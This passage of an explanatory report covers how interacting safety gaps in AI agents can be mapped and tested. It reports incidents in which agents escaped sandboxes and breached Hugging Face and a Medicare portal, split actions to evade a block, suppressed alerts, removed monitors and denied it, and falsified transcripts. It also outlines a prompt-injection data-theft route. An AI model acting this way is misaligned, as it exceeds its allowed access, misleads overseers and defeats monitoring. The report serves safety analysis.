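In ordinary software, the code can guide the filter. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) looks for pairs of features that use the same variable. According to the paper, this also catches interactions among three features, since those consist of links between pairs. The 18 failing triples are consistent with this, because two updates can be connected without causing a failure. Finding the connected pairs may therefore show where to look even when every pair passes its test. This is harder to do for an agent, because its parts don't interact only through named variables. The model reads its memories,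 instructions and tool descriptions as one text, and any passage may affect how it uses another.

### Covering many combinations with few tests

A single test can check many combinations at once. Suppose a company has three gaps, A, B and C, each of which can be open or closed. Testing every arrangement takes eight tests, but four are enough to cover every pair:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
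| 1 | closed | closed | closed |
| 2 | closed | open | open |
| 3 | open | closed | open |
| 4 | open | open | closed |

A covering array is a table of tests in which every pair of gaps appears in all four arrangements: both closed, both open, and each one open alone. Choosing tests this way is called combinatorial testing.

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of gaps. Eight tests can cover all 190 pairs among 20 gaps. The company closes every gap in the first test, then opens each gap in a different set of four of the other seven tests. There are 35 such sets, enough for all 20 gaps. Any two sets share at least one test, so every pair of gaps is open together at least once. No two sets are the same, so each gap in a pair is also open without the other. Covering triples takes more tests, but LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows an array that covers every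 triple among ten on/off settings in 13 tests, compared with 1,024 for all arrangements.

Records of real failures support testing only small combinations of conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once for each failure. For example, a failure that happens only when a microwave oven is at high power and its timer is set to 20 minutes requires two conditions. In 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings would have found 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. None of the failures in any of the software required more than six.

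If no failure needs more than six conditions, testing every combination of six is as good as testing everything. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions and warns that testing pairs alone is not enough. For example, the four tests for A, B and C never open all three gaps together, so they would miss a three-way danger like the lethal trifecta.

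A covering array can find a failure without showing which gaps caused it. In the eight-test plan for 20 gaps, seven of the tests leave an average of about 11 gaps open. A gap that causes failures by itself will make four of those tests fail and may hide any interaction in them. The company should repair or exclude such gaps before using the array, then run smaller tests to trace each remaining failure. Covering arrays also don't measure the size of an interaction, so the company still needs a 2×2 design for that.

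### Whether the method works for language models

Kuhn and colleagues say that testing small combinations is equivalent to testing everything only if the software doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and its inputs have few possible values. An agent meets neither condition, because its behaviour depends on the order of messages and tool calls, and its inputs are free text. A combination that passes a test once may also fail the next time.

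Covering arrays can still find problems in language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues reordered the four answers in multiple-choice questions. They used six of the 24 possible orders, chosen so that any three answers appeared in every order relative to one another. GPT-3.5 Turbo often changed its answer, for some questions in at least half of the new versions.

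Researchers have to run the combinations a covering array leaves out to learn how much it misses. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for four models that answer questions about pictures. They altered each picture in 20 ways, such as blurring it, and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tested all 400 combinations.

Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly when each change was made alone, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination of changes. In one example, the model answered correctly with either a slight blur or a few misread letters in the question, but with both, its answer changed from "black" to "brown". Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average score would not have shown how many questions failed under at least one combination. About 90% of the failures happened again when Wan and Wang repeated the tests, so random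 variation was not the main cause.

They then tried covering arrays with 25 tests. The arrays covered every pair of values among four factors: the type and strength of the change to the picture, and the type and strength of the change to the question. If every failure had depended on only two of these factors, the arrays would have found all the vulnerable questions, but they found 53% to 57%. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68% in 25 tests. But 11% to 14% of the questions that passed all 25 of the most severe combinations failed under a milder one. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that passes the harshest tests will pass the easier ones.

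Wan and Wang tested small models and measured wrong answers, not unsafe actions. Still, they directly tested whether small combinations are enough, and for these models they were not. The 18 failing triples in the agent study also suggest this, but because of how the team selected them, we can't tell what share of all failures they represent. A company can use a covering array to search for dangerous combinations with relatively little testing, but a clean result doesn't justify the confidence that NIST places in one for ordinary software.

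In their most effective search, Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often they had caused failures in other models and tested the riskiest first. On pictures not used in the ranking, 25 tests found about 80% of the vulnerable questions. A company that records which combinations broke its earlier agents could choose its first tests for a new agent in the same way.

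## How to draw a map of interacting gaps

A company needs a map of its deployment that lists the safety gaps, the ways they make each other worse, and what somebody has decided to do about each dangerous combination. It needs the map because test records show which combinations have already broken its agents, but not which untested combinations are the most worrying or who is responsible for them.

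One team can rarely draw the map alone. Neumann and Singh point out that each party in an AI supply chain usually sees only the parts it manages. The developer of the office assistant's model doesn't know which files the assistant can open, and the company using the assistant may not know what changed in the model's latest version. What looks like one part may also be several. A moderation service that a company buys as a single filter can contain a model, further filters and a queue for human reviewers, each with its own gaps.

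### The procedure

1. Write each safety claim as a sentence that a test could prove false. "The assistant handles email safely" is too vague to fail. "The assistant sends no email outside the company until an employee approves it" fails the first time an unapproved email goes out.
2. Record the conditions of the evidence: the model version, the length of the sessions, the tools, the number of runs and the date. The number of runs matters because 300 runs without a failure show only that the true failure rate is probably below 1%.
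3. List the planned changes, such as a new tool, a longer context window or a cheaper model for writing summaries. If a change will take the system outside the conditions of the evidence, the claim becomes a gap even though nothing has failed.
4. For every pair of gaps, ask whether one makes the other likelier to cause a failure, more harmful, reachable (by supplying a missing step) or harder to see. Ask in both directions, and answer as if the company had closed all the other gaps. Write a reason beside each yes, and "unknown" where nobody knows.
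5. Mark the joint conditions that involve three or more gaps. To find them, start from an outcome the company could not accept and list everything that would have to be true for it to happen. Then take away one item at a time. If the outcome is still possible without an item, remove that item from the list.
6. Choose which combinations to test, since there are far too many to test them all. The best candidates combine severe possible harm with an uncertain answer. If the answer is already obvious, as with a delete tool that needs no confirmation, the company should spend its time on the repair.
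7. Give every gap and every joint condition an owner, a decision and a trigger for review. The owner is a named person with the authority to change the system. The decision may be to repair the gap, restrict the system, run a test or accept the risk until a stated date. The trigger is an event that somebody will notice, such as a new model version or a near miss.

Each joint condition needs an owner who considers its gaps together, because those gaps often belong to different teams. If the security team owns the assistant's weakness to prompt injection and the IT department owns the email tool, each can reasonably rate its own gap as minor, as Microsoft did with the invisible text in Copilot.

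### The debt card

A company can record this information on the debt cards that Wallich and Douglas propose. Each card links a safety claim to the evidence for it and to the organisation's decision.

The claim is the sentence from the first step. The evidence includes test results and the test conditions. Wallich and Douglas want companies to assess in advance how their evidence will degrade, so a card should name the changes that would make its evidence out of date. They also want better treatment of uncertainty, so if the assistant obeyed 4 of 100 hostile emails, the card should say that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. The decision is whatever the company chose to do, including leaving the gap open. Because a card links the decision to the evidence, the company can see which decisions to reconsider when a test no longer applies.

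Wallich and Douglas illustrate the register with two cards for a chatbot that gains a 128,000-token context window and tools. Suppose the office assistant began as a chatbot that answered employees' questions in sessions of up to 8,000 tokens, and then received the same upgrade. The two cards below cover that upgrade. Their details are invented, and they have extra fields for interactions, owners and reviews.

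| Field | Card 1: longer context | Card 2: tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant follows an employee's rule until the employee withdraws it | The assistant sends no customer data outside the company |
| Evidence | 2 violations in 500 sessions of up to 8,000 tokens, without compaction | No leaks in 500 sessions, but the chatbot could not send anything |
| Change | Sessions can be 16 times as long | The assistant can search the shared drive and read and send email |
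| Status | Untested beyond 8,000 tokens | Untested with tools |
| Interaction | Card 2 makes a forgotten rule more harmful, because the assistant can now act on its mistake | Card 1 makes a leak likelier, because the forgotten rule may be one about sending |
| Decision | Test longer sessions with compaction, and start a new session every 8,000 tokens until then | Hold every outgoing email for approval until the tests are complete |
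| Owner | Head of the assistant team | Head of IT security |
| Review when | The model, the summarizer or the context length changes | Anyone adds a tool or widens file access, or an unapproved email goes out |

The evidence on the second card is weaker than it looks. The chatbot leaked nothing in 500 sessions because it had no way to, so its record would have been just as clean even if it had been willing to send customer data to anyone. Without the interaction field, both cards would also look fairly harmless. The first would describe a chatbot that occasionally forgets what an employee told it, and the second would describe a useful set of tools with no recorded failures.

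### The same example as a matrix and a graph

Each of these changes can open more than one gap. Suppose a closer look at the upgraded assistant, before the company adds any approval step, finds five:

- Lost rules: the assistant stops following a rule from earlier in the session.
- Injection: it obeys instructions in emails and documents from outside.
- Broad access: it can open every file on the shared drive, though most tasks need only a few.
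- Free sending: it can email outsiders without approval.
- Thin log: the activity log records what the assistant reported and omits what its tools did.

Each row of the matrix below shows how one gap affects the gap in each column if all the others are closed. The thin log has no column because none of the other gaps makes it worse.

| | Lost rules | Injection | Broad access | Free sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
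| Lost rules | | likelier? | no effect | likelier |
| Injection | no effect | | no effect | likelier |
| Broad access | no effect | no effect | | more harmful |
| Free sending | more harmful | more harmful | more harmful | |
| Thin log | harder to see | harder to see | harder to see | harder to see |

The question mark stands for a guess. An employee may have told the assistant to ignore instructions in outside email, and losing that rule could make injection more likely. Nobody has tested this, so the pair is a good candidate for a 2×2 experiment. Free sending is the place to start, since seven of the 11 marked cells are in its row or column.

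However, the matrix covers only pairs of gaps, so it leaves out the worst outcome, theft of the customer list. An attacker can steal the list only if three gaps are open at once: injection, broad access and free sending. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

The company could instead fill in each cell assuming that the other gaps are open. All three pairs would then carry a warning about theft. But the matrix would look the same for a system with three separate dangers, each needing only two of the gaps. Closing one gap in that system would still leave one danger, whereas closing any one gap in the company's system prevents the theft.

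A graph can show the difference by joining each outcome to all the gaps it needs:

```
lost rules + free sending                 -->  an email that an employee had forbidden
injection + free sending                  -->  spam in the company's name
broad access + free sending               -->  a private file attached by mistake
injection + broad access + free sending   -->  a stolen customer list
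```

The thin log would have an arrow to all four outcomes because it delays their discovery, though each could happen without it. The graph shows what can happen but not how often, so the company still needs to estimate the exposure for each line.

### Hazard matrices, cut sets and control actions

People who study natural disasters use the same kind of matrix. An earthquake can cause a landslide, which can block a river and cause a flood. Gill and Malamud (2012), in *Reviewing and visualising interaction relationships for natural hazards*, warn that assessing one hazard at a time ignores these domino effects and can underestimate the overall risk. Their 2014 review, *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards*, identifies 90 interactions among 21 hazards, which leaves about four-fifths of the 441 cells in a 21-by-21 grid empty. This is encouraging for a company with a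 long list of gaps, although nobody knows whether gaps in AI systems interact as rarely.

The review mainly counts interactions in which one hazard triggers another or makes it more probable. A company that copied this method would miss gaps that make others more harmful or harder to see. The arrows also describe chains, which a single earthquake can be enough to start. The theft of the customer list instead requires injection, broad access and free sending to all be present, and injection does not cause the other two.

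A general matrix also has to fit local conditions. *Construction of regional multi-hazard interaction frameworks, with an application to Guatemala* identifies 50 possible interactions among 19 hazard types for the whole country, and 114 among 33 hazard subtypes for the southern highlands. A software vendor could give its customers a standard matrix for office assistants, but each customer would have to adapt it to their own tools and data.

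Fault trees are better suited to showing when several conditions must hold together. Engineers start with an unwanted outcome and work back to its causes, joining them with AND when the outcome needs all of them and with OR when any one is enough. A cut set is a group of causes that together produce the outcome, and it is minimal if no smaller group within it would be enough.

Suppose the assistant has one more gap: its answers can load images from outside addresses, which gives an attacker another way to get data out. The tree for the theft is then:

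theft = injection AND broad access AND (free sending OR outside images)

Multiplying out the brackets gives two minimal cut sets:

- injection, broad access and free sending
- injection, broad access and outside images

Requiring approval for every email blocks the first route but leaves the second open. Closing either the injection gap or the broad access gap blocks both routes. Ranking the gaps by how many pairs they worsen might have put free sending first, which would have been a mistake for this outcome.

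Engineers can estimate how often a cut set will occur by multiplying the probabilities of its members, but only if the members are independent. Suppose two safeguards are each off on one day in 100. Both will be off on one day in 10,000 if they fail independently, but they may both be off on one day in 100 if the same administrator's setting controls them. The map should therefore include any setting, person or supplier that could open several gaps at once.

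A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives analysts a more systematic way to look for others. They draw a diagram of who controls what, including the instructions each controller gives and the feedback it receives. They then ask whether harm could result from not giving each instruction, giving it in the wrong circumstances, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Analysts call an instruction that could lead to harm in one of these ways an unsafe control action.

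For the office assistant, one such instruction is an employee's approval of an outgoing email. If the approval screen shows the recipient and subject line but not the attachment, an employee can approve an email that goes to a genuine customer but has another customer's file attached. The tool waited for approval, the screen worked as its designers intended and the employee answered the question on it, so no part of the system failed. In the fault tree, adding approval closes the free-sending gap, but STPA shows when that gap may remain partly open.

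### Systems methods applied to a coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They define loss of control as the inability to constrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They did not have access to a real company, so they modelled a typical one from published safety frameworks, reports on particular models, and legislation. Their model includes substantial safeguards, such as automated monitoring, human review of code and limits on what the agent can run.

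The study does not use fault trees, on the grounds that they trace harm to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event. This criticism applies more to how engineers usually use fault trees than to the logic itself. A tree can include "the assistant can email outsiders without approval" even though the email tool works as designed. But an ordinary tree represents gradual change poorly, and gradual change is a large part of the study's findings.

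One of the three methods, STECA, applies STPA's ideas to an early description of a system. Carlucci and colleagues used it to compare the public record with what a working system of control would need, and found about 50 points that were missing, inconsistent or in doubt. Four duties had no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict a model and the reporting of incidents. Four safeguards had something to enforce their rules but nobody responsible for updating them. The public record also named someone who could allow a model's temporary use before a full audit, but nobody who could cut back that use. Developers may have assigned these duties internally without saying so. Still, the findings are a good reason to name an owner on every card.

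One study used STPA to examine the danger that a company's safeguards no longer match the abilities of its model. In one scenario, the safety team correctly decides to shut the agent down, but approval takes so long that the agent has already done the damage. Neither testing the model alone nor checking that the shutdown command works would reveal this problem.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, asks how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result. The team identified four patterns:

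- Controls drift together. Exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never find anything, and reviewers face more code in the same number of hours. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the same pressures cause all of them, so safeguards that should back each other up weaken at the same time.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
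- The agent's own code gradually becomes the standard for judging its later work. If it makes a systematic mistake, the mistake can end up in the tests that should catch it.
- A human reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and checks whether the two agree, when the reviewer should be judging the code independently.

The drifting controls are a shared cause, like the administrator's setting. In the modelled company, one set of policies governs the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. A map that recorded only pairs of gaps would show several separate weaknesses, but not that the same decisions were making all of them worse.

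These results are hypotheses, since Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to check them against. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw the system differently. They dropped two patterns, one because it was unrealistic with the safeguards in place and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. The study has no comparison group, so we can't tell whether these methods find more than a few experienced engineers would in an afternoon. FRAM assumes that everyone is trying to do their job, so it is unsuitable for gaps that an attacker, or a model evading its monitors, would exploit.

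### Objections to the register

A company with limited time might do better to run evaluations than to draw a map, because writing "untested" on a card doesn't make a system safer. Reasoning about how two gaps interact also can't replace measuring the interaction.

But an evaluation tests only what somebody chose to test, and the map helps a company make that choice. Some gaps also lie outside the model, such as when nobody has the power to restrict its use, and no test of the model's abilities would find them. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend using systems methods alongside model evaluations. The objection does hold for a register that never leads to a test. A company can detect this by counting the "unknown" entries it has resolved since the last review.

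A card that connects a claim, its evidence and an organisation's decision also has no obvious place for the people a failure would hurt. This omission is serious because Wallich and Douglas themselves say that the harm falls largely on third parties. If the office assistant leaks a customer's medical invoice, the company may record this as one complaint, while the customer may lose much more.

The company could add a field to the register for who would be harmed and ask some of those people to help fill it in. The Guatemala study took this approach to natural hazards, using a workshop with 16 participants as one of its five types of evidence. Customers may well notice harms that engineers overlook. But adding a field doesn't give them a say in the decision, and they can't object to a risk the company has accepted if the register is secret.

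The entries in the matrix are also mostly guesses, and giving them numbers can make them look like measurements. If one engineer puts the chance of a harmful combination at 0.1% and another at 5%, their estimates of exposure differ by a factor of 50, and an average would hide the disagreement. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards, because without data on how often things go wrong, a ranking would have seemed more precise than it was.

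A guess is good enough for deciding what to test first, as long as nobody later uses it as evidence that a combination is safe. The words in the matrix above suit guesses better than scores from one to five, which would suggest more precision than a guess has. Recording how many people independently proposed each interaction would also help, since an interaction that only one of ten engineers noticed may be a mistake or the most useful entry on the map. When test results arrive, the measured interaction contrast should replace the guess.

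No AI company appears to have published a trial of the register, which Wallich and Douglas present in a position paper. The nearest precedent, the Dronology team's list of safety debts, supports the idea only in part, because a fresh hazard review, not the list, revealed the problem with the boat. In a useful trial, a company would write down its guesses about pairs of gaps, test a random sample that includes some marked "no effect", and report how often they were right.

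### What regulators and laboratories require

The EU's rules for the most advanced models come close to requiring some of this analysis. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary code that describes how developers can meet the safety obligations of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. According to the page, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that chapter's standard far beyond current industry practice.

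The Code covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Developers must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is, and justify both judgements, so checking each risk separately is not enough to comply with the Code.

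The Code also accounts for interactions between risks and their causes. It defines a source of risk as a factor that may cause harm "alone or in combination with other factors". When developers identify risks, they must consider the nature of each one, and the Code lists the ability to trigger other risks as a relevant characteristic. They must also describe the limitations of their safety measures. The Code's example involves two measures that interact, since training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to detect.

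But Samwald and colleagues do not prescribe a method for judging the overall risk, and the Code does not require developers to examine pairs of gaps or list joint conditions. A developer could meet the requirement with a general argument that its risks are acceptable together. Whether the EU's AI Office would accept that argument probably depends on how closely the Office examines it.

The Code is much more specific about triggers for review. Before releasing a model, a developer must state the foreseeable conditions in which the model's safety justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, or something else seriously undermines the justification, the developer must update its report. The Code lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that could undermine the justification. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must complete a full new assessment before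 releasing the changed model. A longer context window is not among the examples, though it could qualify if it changed the model's abilities or behaviour enough.

The evidence on the laboratories' own frameworks is less direct. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents that included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the versions current in early 2026. They did not examine whether these frameworks require an analysis of combined gaps, but they concluded that current approaches to managing the risks of advanced AI "have little to say" about interactions among a company's staff, policies and technical systems. The laboratories may do more internally than they publish, but outsiders can't confirm it.

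General standards don't fill the gap either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and address systems built for narrow tasks.

The Code's safety chapter also applies only to the developers of the most advanced models. They must consider the software that others will connect to those models, as far as they can foresee it. But a mid-sized company that gives its office assistant access to email and a shared drive has no duties under the chapter, even though only that company can see which of the assistant's gaps are open at the same time.

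## When monitoring or response is one of the gaps

The thin log lets the office assistant's other failures go on for longer. As an invented example, suppose the assistant emails the wrong customer's invoice twice a week and each mistake costs $100. An employee who checks the outgoing mail every Friday would find the fault after about $200 of mistakes. If nobody checks and the first complaint arrives after 12 weeks, the mistakes will have cost $2,400.

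A monitoring gap also removes evidence of the other gaps. A company uses the failures it has recorded to estimate how likely a failure is. If it records none, it will probably put a low exposure on the debt card and leave the repair until last.

Monitoring helps least with failures that people notice anyway. Summer Yue watched OpenClaw delete her email but had no way to stop it quickly, so a better log would not have saved her inbox.

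### The containment test

A company can stop a harm only if the harm takes longer to happen than the company takes to notice the failure and act on it:

time to harm > detection time + response time

The time to harm and the detection time both start when the failure starts. The response time runs from detection until the system has stopped, so it includes the time needed to find someone with the authority to stop it.

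The chatbot on the debt cards provides an example, again with invented figures. Before its upgrade, an employee who got a wrong answer about a contract might take two days to act on it. The company reviewed each day's conversations within 24 hours and needed another four hours to correct a mistake, so it could usually prevent the harm by correcting the answer within 28 hours. After the upgrade, the assistant can send the customer list to a stranger two minutes after reading a hostile email. The same daily review would now find the first leak too late to stop it and could prevent only a second one.

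The company can change either side of the inequality. If it holds every outgoing email for 30 minutes, the time to harm rises to 32 minutes. An automated monitor that raises an alert within five minutes, and an employee who can stop the assistant within ten, would then be fast enough. If the assistant works through the night, they would have to be that fast at night too.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies the same reasoning to people who misuse a chatbot. Its hypothetical developer plans to respond to new risks within a month. That is too slow if a way around the safeguards lets a user cause large-scale harm in a few days, but it may be fast enough to stop a novice who would need months.

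Software can respond much faster. *AIR* (2026) tests a system that automatically detects and contains agents' failures. The system decided whether an incident had occurred in a small fraction of the agent's running time, but typically took about as long as the agent's own work to contain the damage and restore the environment. The measurement starts when the agent's behaviour triggers a rule, so it covers only failures that a rule anticipates. Other failures can continue until somebody notices them.

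### An evaluation that reached another company

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

The ExploitGym evaluation measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no direct internet access. Instead, agents looking for ways to cheat used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged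 messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the breach:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
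- On 5 July, after the shared service had failed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July and first extracted private information from Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours later. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, 276 hours after the agents had regained internet access. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. The containment test for this period is therefore:

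76 hours < 276 hours + 5.5 hours

The response on 19 July would have been fast enough if the alert had come in the first two days. But the late-May warning came more than six weeks before the breach, so someone at OpenAI had already detected the problem and the company had failed to respond. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This accounts for the poor response on 5 July but not for the decision on 27 June, when the responders knew that the agents were exchanging messages.

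The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, not from the incident at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced that incident on 16 July, and OpenAI, as a customer, contacted it the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored.

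### Which gap worsened which

The middle column of this table lists what the investigations report. The last column is mostly inference about how the gaps interacted.

| Gap | What the investigations report | Likely effect on the other gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards disabled for testing | OpenAI removed filters and instructions that its customers' versions have, in order to measure the models' full abilities | Made agents likelier to attack the sandbox, so more depended on isolation |
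| Imperfect isolation | Agents reached each other and the internet through one shared service | Supplied the step between cheating on a test and attacking another company |
| Missing monitoring | OpenAI did not monitor the reasoning of every model that was using tools | Hid the attack and let it continue for days |
| Missed warnings | Staff saw signs three times, and the evaluations continued or restarted | Left the isolation gap open after people had found it |
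| Training for persistence and collaboration | OpenAI had trained the research model for both | Made agents likelier to find weaknesses and to share them |

The evidence is strongest for the disabled safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary results, adding the instructions and harness from its commercial coding product could cut this tendency to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on some records from the incident, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Disabling safeguards was still a reasonable way to measure what the models could do, but it required effective isolation.

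Persistence mattered most on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. An agent that gave up sooner would have had less reason to look for a way out.

The effect of training for collaboration is less certain. OpenAI believes that the agents learned to share information when they were trained with an official collaboration tool, then shared it without the tool. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. This finding supports the claim that communication made the isolation failure more harmful, but it does not show why the agents came to share information.

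The monitoring gap may have helped to produce the behaviour as well as hide it. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could already use the message board and reach the internet. It later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that probing of the surrounding systems and serious unauthorised communication had both increased. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which make a model more likely to repeat it. If OpenAI had stopped the run in May, the model might have behaved differently in July, although nobody has tested this.

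The shared service also opened two gaps at once, because agents used it to reach both the internet and each other. Isolation from the internet and isolation between agents depended on the same software, though they looked like separate safeguards. The two safeguards controlled by one administrator's setting have the same weakness. OpenAI now recommends controls that are independent of one another.

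OpenAI describes no experiment that varied two of the five gaps together, so nobody can calculate an interaction contrast for the incident. The agents' motive is also partly open to interpretation. OpenAI's technical report emphasises their search for ready-made solutions, while METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. METR read the agents' written reasoning, but there was so much that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

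### What monitoring would have caught

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's earlier monitoring focused on the runs it considered riskiest and did not cover every run with tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that closely tracking agents' logs is basic practice.

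OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Automated systems examine a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

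OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is enough time for a response that takes half an hour, so the incident would have passed the containment test.

That estimate comes from OpenAI alone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. OpenAI also made the estimate after it knew what the attack looked like, and a monitor may do worse on an unfamiliar kind of attack. The 30-minute target doesn't include the time before the monitor first detects the behaviour.

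An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, investigated it and let the run continue. The new rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can clear it may therefore matter as much as the better monitor. The pause also has to come early. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At that average rate, the agents would have taken about 290 actions during an hour's delay.

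### Permitted steps and an unapproved outcome

A monitor can check every action and still miss a failure if it judges each action separately. Suppose an employee lets the office assistant copy files into a project folder and give suppliers access to that folder. Both are ordinary tasks. If the assistant copies the customer list into the folder and later gives a supplier access, the supplier can read the list even though nobody approved that.

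An agent that works longer has more chances to produce such a sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and used internally under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Like an attacker who sends many hostile emails, it is more likely to get through the more times it tries, even though the restriction is just as strong.

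In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on a public site. After about an hour, the model found a way out of its sandbox and posted its results on the public site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several used the idea in their own entries.

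In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. An automated check blocked one of its steps, so the model rearranged the work until no single part triggered the check. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and the purpose became clear only from the whole sequence and from the model's reasoning, where it stated openly that it was trying to avoid the check.

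Persistence and step-by-step approval make each other worse here. A model that stops at the first refusal rarely gets far enough to combine its permissions in this way, and a monitor that reviews the whole session may detect a persistent model that does.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it. It also built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions for longer, because it had found that its models got worse at this in long sessions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

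This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no detection rates, and a replayed model does not always repeat its earlier actions. OpenAI also changed the training and the monitoring together, so we can't tell from the quiet weeks which change helped.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

An agent with enough access can also create a monitoring gap during a task. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports two cases from October 2026, both during internal coding work. In the first, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol had an instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat. It decided that this included safety notifications and suppressed automatic security alerts. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied doing so.

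CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI saw several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI does not know whether the models were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid being monitored. In either case, the damage depended on a second gap, in permissions, since an agent can't remove a monitor it has no permission to change.

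Agents may also interfere with the records that investigators use later. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors rely on. A company can reduce this risk by keeping its logs where the agent can't write to them and by setting an alert for when a monitor stops reporting.

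### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It read non-public files, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The defence minister said the portal holds only aggregated data.

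Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents released in parliament. It gives the date as 19 June because it was already early that morning in Australia.

| Stage | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
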